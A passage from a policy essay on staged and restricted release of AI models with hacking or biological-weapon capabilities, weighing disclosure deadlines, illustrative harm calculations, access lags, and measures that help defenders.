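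Most vendors meet Project Zero's deadlines. Between February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, and July 2025, Project Zero recorded 1,927 new or fixed flaws. Vendors fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% within the grace period. The remaining 60 flaws became public without a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, but there is no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so fixes for other flaws may have been delayed.

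Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws gives attackers little help in the short term. Its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. AI weakens this argument. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the public descriptions and the code's change history.

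A patch also needs time to reach users. Since 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* has normally given vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before the details are published. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the details come out on day 77. Willis (2021) signalled that the team intended to shorten the 90-day deadline, but it was still in force four years later, when Willis (2025) described a different delay. A chip maker may send a fix to a phone maker, but the phone maker's customers remain exposed until they install an update that includes it. Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, without giving the technical details, so that companies further down the chain can prepare.

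### Who gains from a head start

If defences against a tool will eventually outweigh its harm, a delay helps only when defenders use it to shorten the time between release and adequate defence. Otherwise it moves the same harm to a later date. GPT-2's delay did poorly by this standard because no adequate defence was ready when it ended. Project Zero's disclosure deadline does better, at least with vendors that can patch faster.

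The benefit of a staged release also depends heavily on who gets early access. In the earlier illustrative calculation, where attackers add 100 units of harm a month, giving all defenders six months of early access cuts the loss from 1,200 units to 600.

Now suppose the early group covers only 40% of targets. Those targets are protected by month 15, but the other 60% get the tool at the general release in month 6 and aren't protected until month 21. Attackers reach scale in month 9. They cause 600 units of harm by month 15, then 60 a month for another six months, for a total of 960. Protected targets gain 48 units of benefit in those six months, so the net loss is 912.

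A rival may also publish an equivalent open-weight model in month 4. Attackers would then reach scale three months later, in month 7, whatever the original developer does.

| Case | Harm to the 40% | Harm to the other 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Early access for all defenders | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Early access for 40% | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Early access for all, rival in month 4 | 320 | 480 | 800 |
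| Early access for 40%, rival in month 4 | 320 | 840 | 1,160 |

If only 40% of targets get early access, only those targets benefit. The excluded targets lose 720 units with or without staging, because staging delays both the attackers and these targets' defences by six months. If a rival model appears, the excluded targets lose more than they would without staging, because attackers no longer have to wait but these targets still do. This assumes that the excluded targets can't use the rival's model to defend themselves, and that attackers don't move from protected targets to unprotected ones. If attackers did move, the excluded targets would lose even more.

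### How long a delay can last

Restricting a model holds attackers back only until they can get something equivalent. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article on the national security site Lawfare, estimates from past trends that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that, according to most assessments, China will have models with cyber abilities like those of Mythos Preview in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

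The two estimates matter for different attackers. A Chinese laboratory could have such a model and share it only with the state, which would end the access lag for Chinese spies but not for ordinary criminals. An open-weight release would end it for both.

Leaks can make the delay much shorter. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers while it prepared to release the parameters, which leaked after 12 days.

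Eight months is barely enough to find and fix a typical flaw. At the speeds recorded earlier, writing and installing a patch takes five to six months, so defenders would have to find the flaw within the first two or three. A backlog of other flaws would quickly use up the remaining time, and the slowest organisations would miss the deadline anyway.

Toner explains why no such delay is likely to last long. A government can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on the few developers with huge computing clusters. But to keep a fixed ability, such as attacking a power grid, away from criminals, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Bernardi and colleagues use GPT-3 to show how costs fall. Training it cost an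 estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a capability that costs $100 million to reproduce today would cost $1 million in four years.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to indefinitely deny terrorists and other rogue actors access to AI that could help engineer weapons of mass destruction. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and having AI companies block malicious use. Their case is strongest where attackers have a lasting advantage. Suppose a tool let attackers add 100 units of harm each month, of which mature defences could stop only 40, while also preventing 40 units of older harm a month. The tool would then permanently cause 20 units of net harm a month, so each month of restriction would prevent 20 units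 even if defenders did nothing with the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues think critical infrastructure may be such a case. Some machines can't be stopped for an update, some run software whose maker has gone out of business, and others work only with an old version, so patches can be delayed for years or even decades. The argument for restriction is weaker for frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser, which is much less exposed.

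Toner also supports short delays, and has found that many people who call for "nonproliferation" really want a delay of only a year or two. The main disagreement is over whether governments can hold back a given level of capability for much longer than that. The falling cost of training suggests that they can't without very intrusive surveillance. But even a restriction that eventually fails is worthwhile if it postpones an attack that nobody can defend against, provided it doesn't do too much harm in the meantime.

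Defenders can also gain time by starting sooner. Toner wants developers to predict dangerous capabilities before they arrive, partly through trials that measure how much a model helps novices. If a good forecast let defenders in the calculation begin four months before the first demonstration, they would finish in month 11 instead of 15. Because attackers reach scale in month 9, the loss would drop from 600 units to 200. However, Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer.

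### Access and the ability to use it

Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting access to the best models for a while, but argue that this achieves little unless many more defenders learn to use them. They also say restriction delays benefits, makes a developer's claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They compare restriction to China's strict Covid controls, which held back infections for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because Chinese vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people had taken them.

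Their proposal starts by choosing which defenders need help most. One option is to give the model to cloud companies and security firms that protect thousands of customers. Another is to prioritise sectors where an attack would do the most damage, such as power, water and transport. Specialists would then turn the model into tools that suit each kind of organisation and test them on simulated equipment before anyone used them in a real water plant. Finally, engineers would work inside organisations that couldn't install the tools themselves. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, offers a small precedent for the second step. It is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and repairing security flaws in hospital systems.

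This would take money and skilled people as well as model access. CSIS notes that the best results for AI-based defence still come mostly from trials and controlled settings, so the plan may take longer than its supporters hope. But the calculation supports the general idea, because bringing the other 60% of targets into the early group cuts the loss from 960 units to 600.

Advocates of open release can use the same numbers to argue for letting everyone start at once, if restriction leaves most defenders behind and attackers will soon get an equivalent model anyway. According to Bernardi and colleagues, open-weight models also encourage innovation, let outsiders examine them and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A hospital can also run one on its own machines without sending patient records or private code to an AI company.

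A restricted release can exclude companies whose products are used in many countries. Mosk names China's Huawei and Lenovo and Russia's Kaspersky among the companies that Anthropic kept out of Glasswing. Flaws that these companies would have found with Mythos Preview may therefore remain in equipment far outside China and Russia.

In the calculation, open release lets attackers operate at scale from month 3. To match early access for 40% of targets, it would have to help defenders finish in about 12.6 months instead of 15. That is a lot to expect when many defenders lack staff rather than software. If a rival publishes an equivalent model in month 4, though, finishing in 14.6 months would be enough. The case for open release is therefore much stronger when an equivalent is about to appear. But the developer can't take back an open-weight model if this judgement is wrong, and small teams can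 cheaply remove its safeguards.

Bernardi and colleagues would put more effort into measures that help no matter who has the model. They compare this to adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from unavoidable warming. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest better detection, networks for sharing threat information, backup systems and plans for fast repair. Such measures can reduce the damage from a successful attack. If backups and repair plans cut every loss by a quarter, the 960 units in the calculation would become 720 and the 1,200 would become 900. Losses would still fall by a quarter even if a forecaster had misjudged all the lags.

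### The last to adapt

Murphy and Stone show why early access for software makers may not protect their customers. In March 2017 the Apache foundation announced a serious flaw in Struts, a free component for building web applications. Equifax, a company that holds credit records, warned its staff and finished patching within days, but missed one application on an old system. Attackers broke in through it 68 days after the announcement. Equifax took another 76 days to notice, and by then the attackers had stolen records on about 148 million Americans.

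Equifax was a large company with a security team. Years before the attack, an audit had found eight weaknesses in how it handled patches and recommended automatic patching and a full list of its computers and software, but the company still hadn't carried out the recommendations when it was attacked. A better model for finding flaws would have made no difference, because the flaw was already public and a patch existed. If Equifax had installed an AI tool to keep track of its software, the tool might have found the forgotten application.

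In 2017, a program called WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Developers who based a release decision on how much criminals could earn would badly underestimate this kind of harm.

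Some customers can't patch when they need to. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a component that many products use to encrypt their connections. The fix was simple, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its software. This took weeks, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came.

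AI will probably reach these organisations unevenly. Tools that check code can work almost anywhere, because most programmers use the same few languages. Tools that monitor a network cost more to install, because they have to fit each company's mix of old and new systems. Murphy and Stone also expect a shortage of security staff if many companies try to hire after the same wave of attacks. An organisation that waits until then could be unable to find people to improve its defences, even if it has the money.

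Companies also have too little reason to prepare, because much of the harm falls on others. When criminals steal customers' details, the customers face the identity theft. AI developers therefore can't assume that companies will use a delay well without help. Developers can help most by improving software that updates itself and by working with firms that run security for others, while governments pay to protect the organisations that neither approach reaches.

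### When defence takes years

Biological threats are harder to defend against than software attacks. Once someone has written a software patch, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A vaccine needs research, safety trials and factories, and health workers then have to give it to millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure, and that an engineered one could spread from a small release before any treatment was ready.

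Attackers face extra steps too. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas a cyberattack needs only a laptop. Attackers may therefore take longer to adapt than they do with software, but a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

An average monthly loss describes such a risk poorly. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that each month in which attackers have a tool and no defence exists carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster. If attackers are ready in month 3 and the defence is ready in month 60, the total chance is about 5.5%. A six-month head start for defenders lowers it only to 5.0%. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers well enough to halve the monthly chance, the total would drop to 2.8%, even without staging. When defences take years, measures that make an attack harder can easily matter more than a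 few months' delay.

Toner suggests measures that don't require knowing which pathogen is coming, including such screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. Developers of such models have a much better reason than developers of a tool that finds browser flaws to keep access restricted after the first few months.

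### What a release decision should specify

A developer should choose early users based on what they can protect, and publish its reasons. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access, mainly so that outsiders can audit a model without fear of losing access if they criticise it. Such a board could also make sure that water companies and foreign software makers were considered fairly alongside the developer's business partners.

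Giving more organisations early access raises the risk of leaks. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of a leak each month, a group of 50 has a 26% chance of at least one in six months, and a group of 200 has a 70% chance. A stolen account for a hosted model does less damage than stolen parameters, because the developer can close the account. Wide early access is therefore much safer when the model stays on the developer's computers.

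The developer should name the products and systems that need protection and define when they count as fixed. Software should count as fixed once most users have installed the patch. The developer could require, for instance, that 80% of exposed systems have patches for the severe flaws found in the first two months. It should also send maintainers no more reports than they can check, or pay for people to help them.

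The developer should measure this progress by the share of systems with each patch, the age of the oldest severe flaw still open, and the number of attacks on flaws that already have a fix, rather than by a count of discovered flaws. It should also give open-weight models the same tests every month to see how close they are to matching its own model. As GPT-2's detector showed, a threshold can guide a release only if the developer decides beforehand what to do if nobody meets it.

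CSIS supports the 30-day pre-release review that a US executive order called for in June 2026. Thirty days may be enough to test a model for dangerous abilities, but Glasswing firms typically needed more than 90 days just to write a patch for a reported flaw. A developer that finds a serious danger during the review will therefore need a separate plan for the repairs.

The delay should end when defenders reach the agreed level of protection or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The date puts pressure on organisations that can work faster, but the developer should allow a limited extension, such as Project Zero's 14 days, when a specific fix is nearly complete. If a capability has no workable defence, a fixed date makes less sense, and the developer should keep its restrictions for as long as they make attacks harder.

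If a rival releases an equivalent model, the developer should reconsider its release decision at once, because the delay then holds back only defenders. In the calculation with early access for 40% of targets, the rival's model appears in month 4, but the other defenders wait until month 6. Giving them access in month 4 would let them finish two months sooner and reduce the loss from 1,160 units to 1,040.
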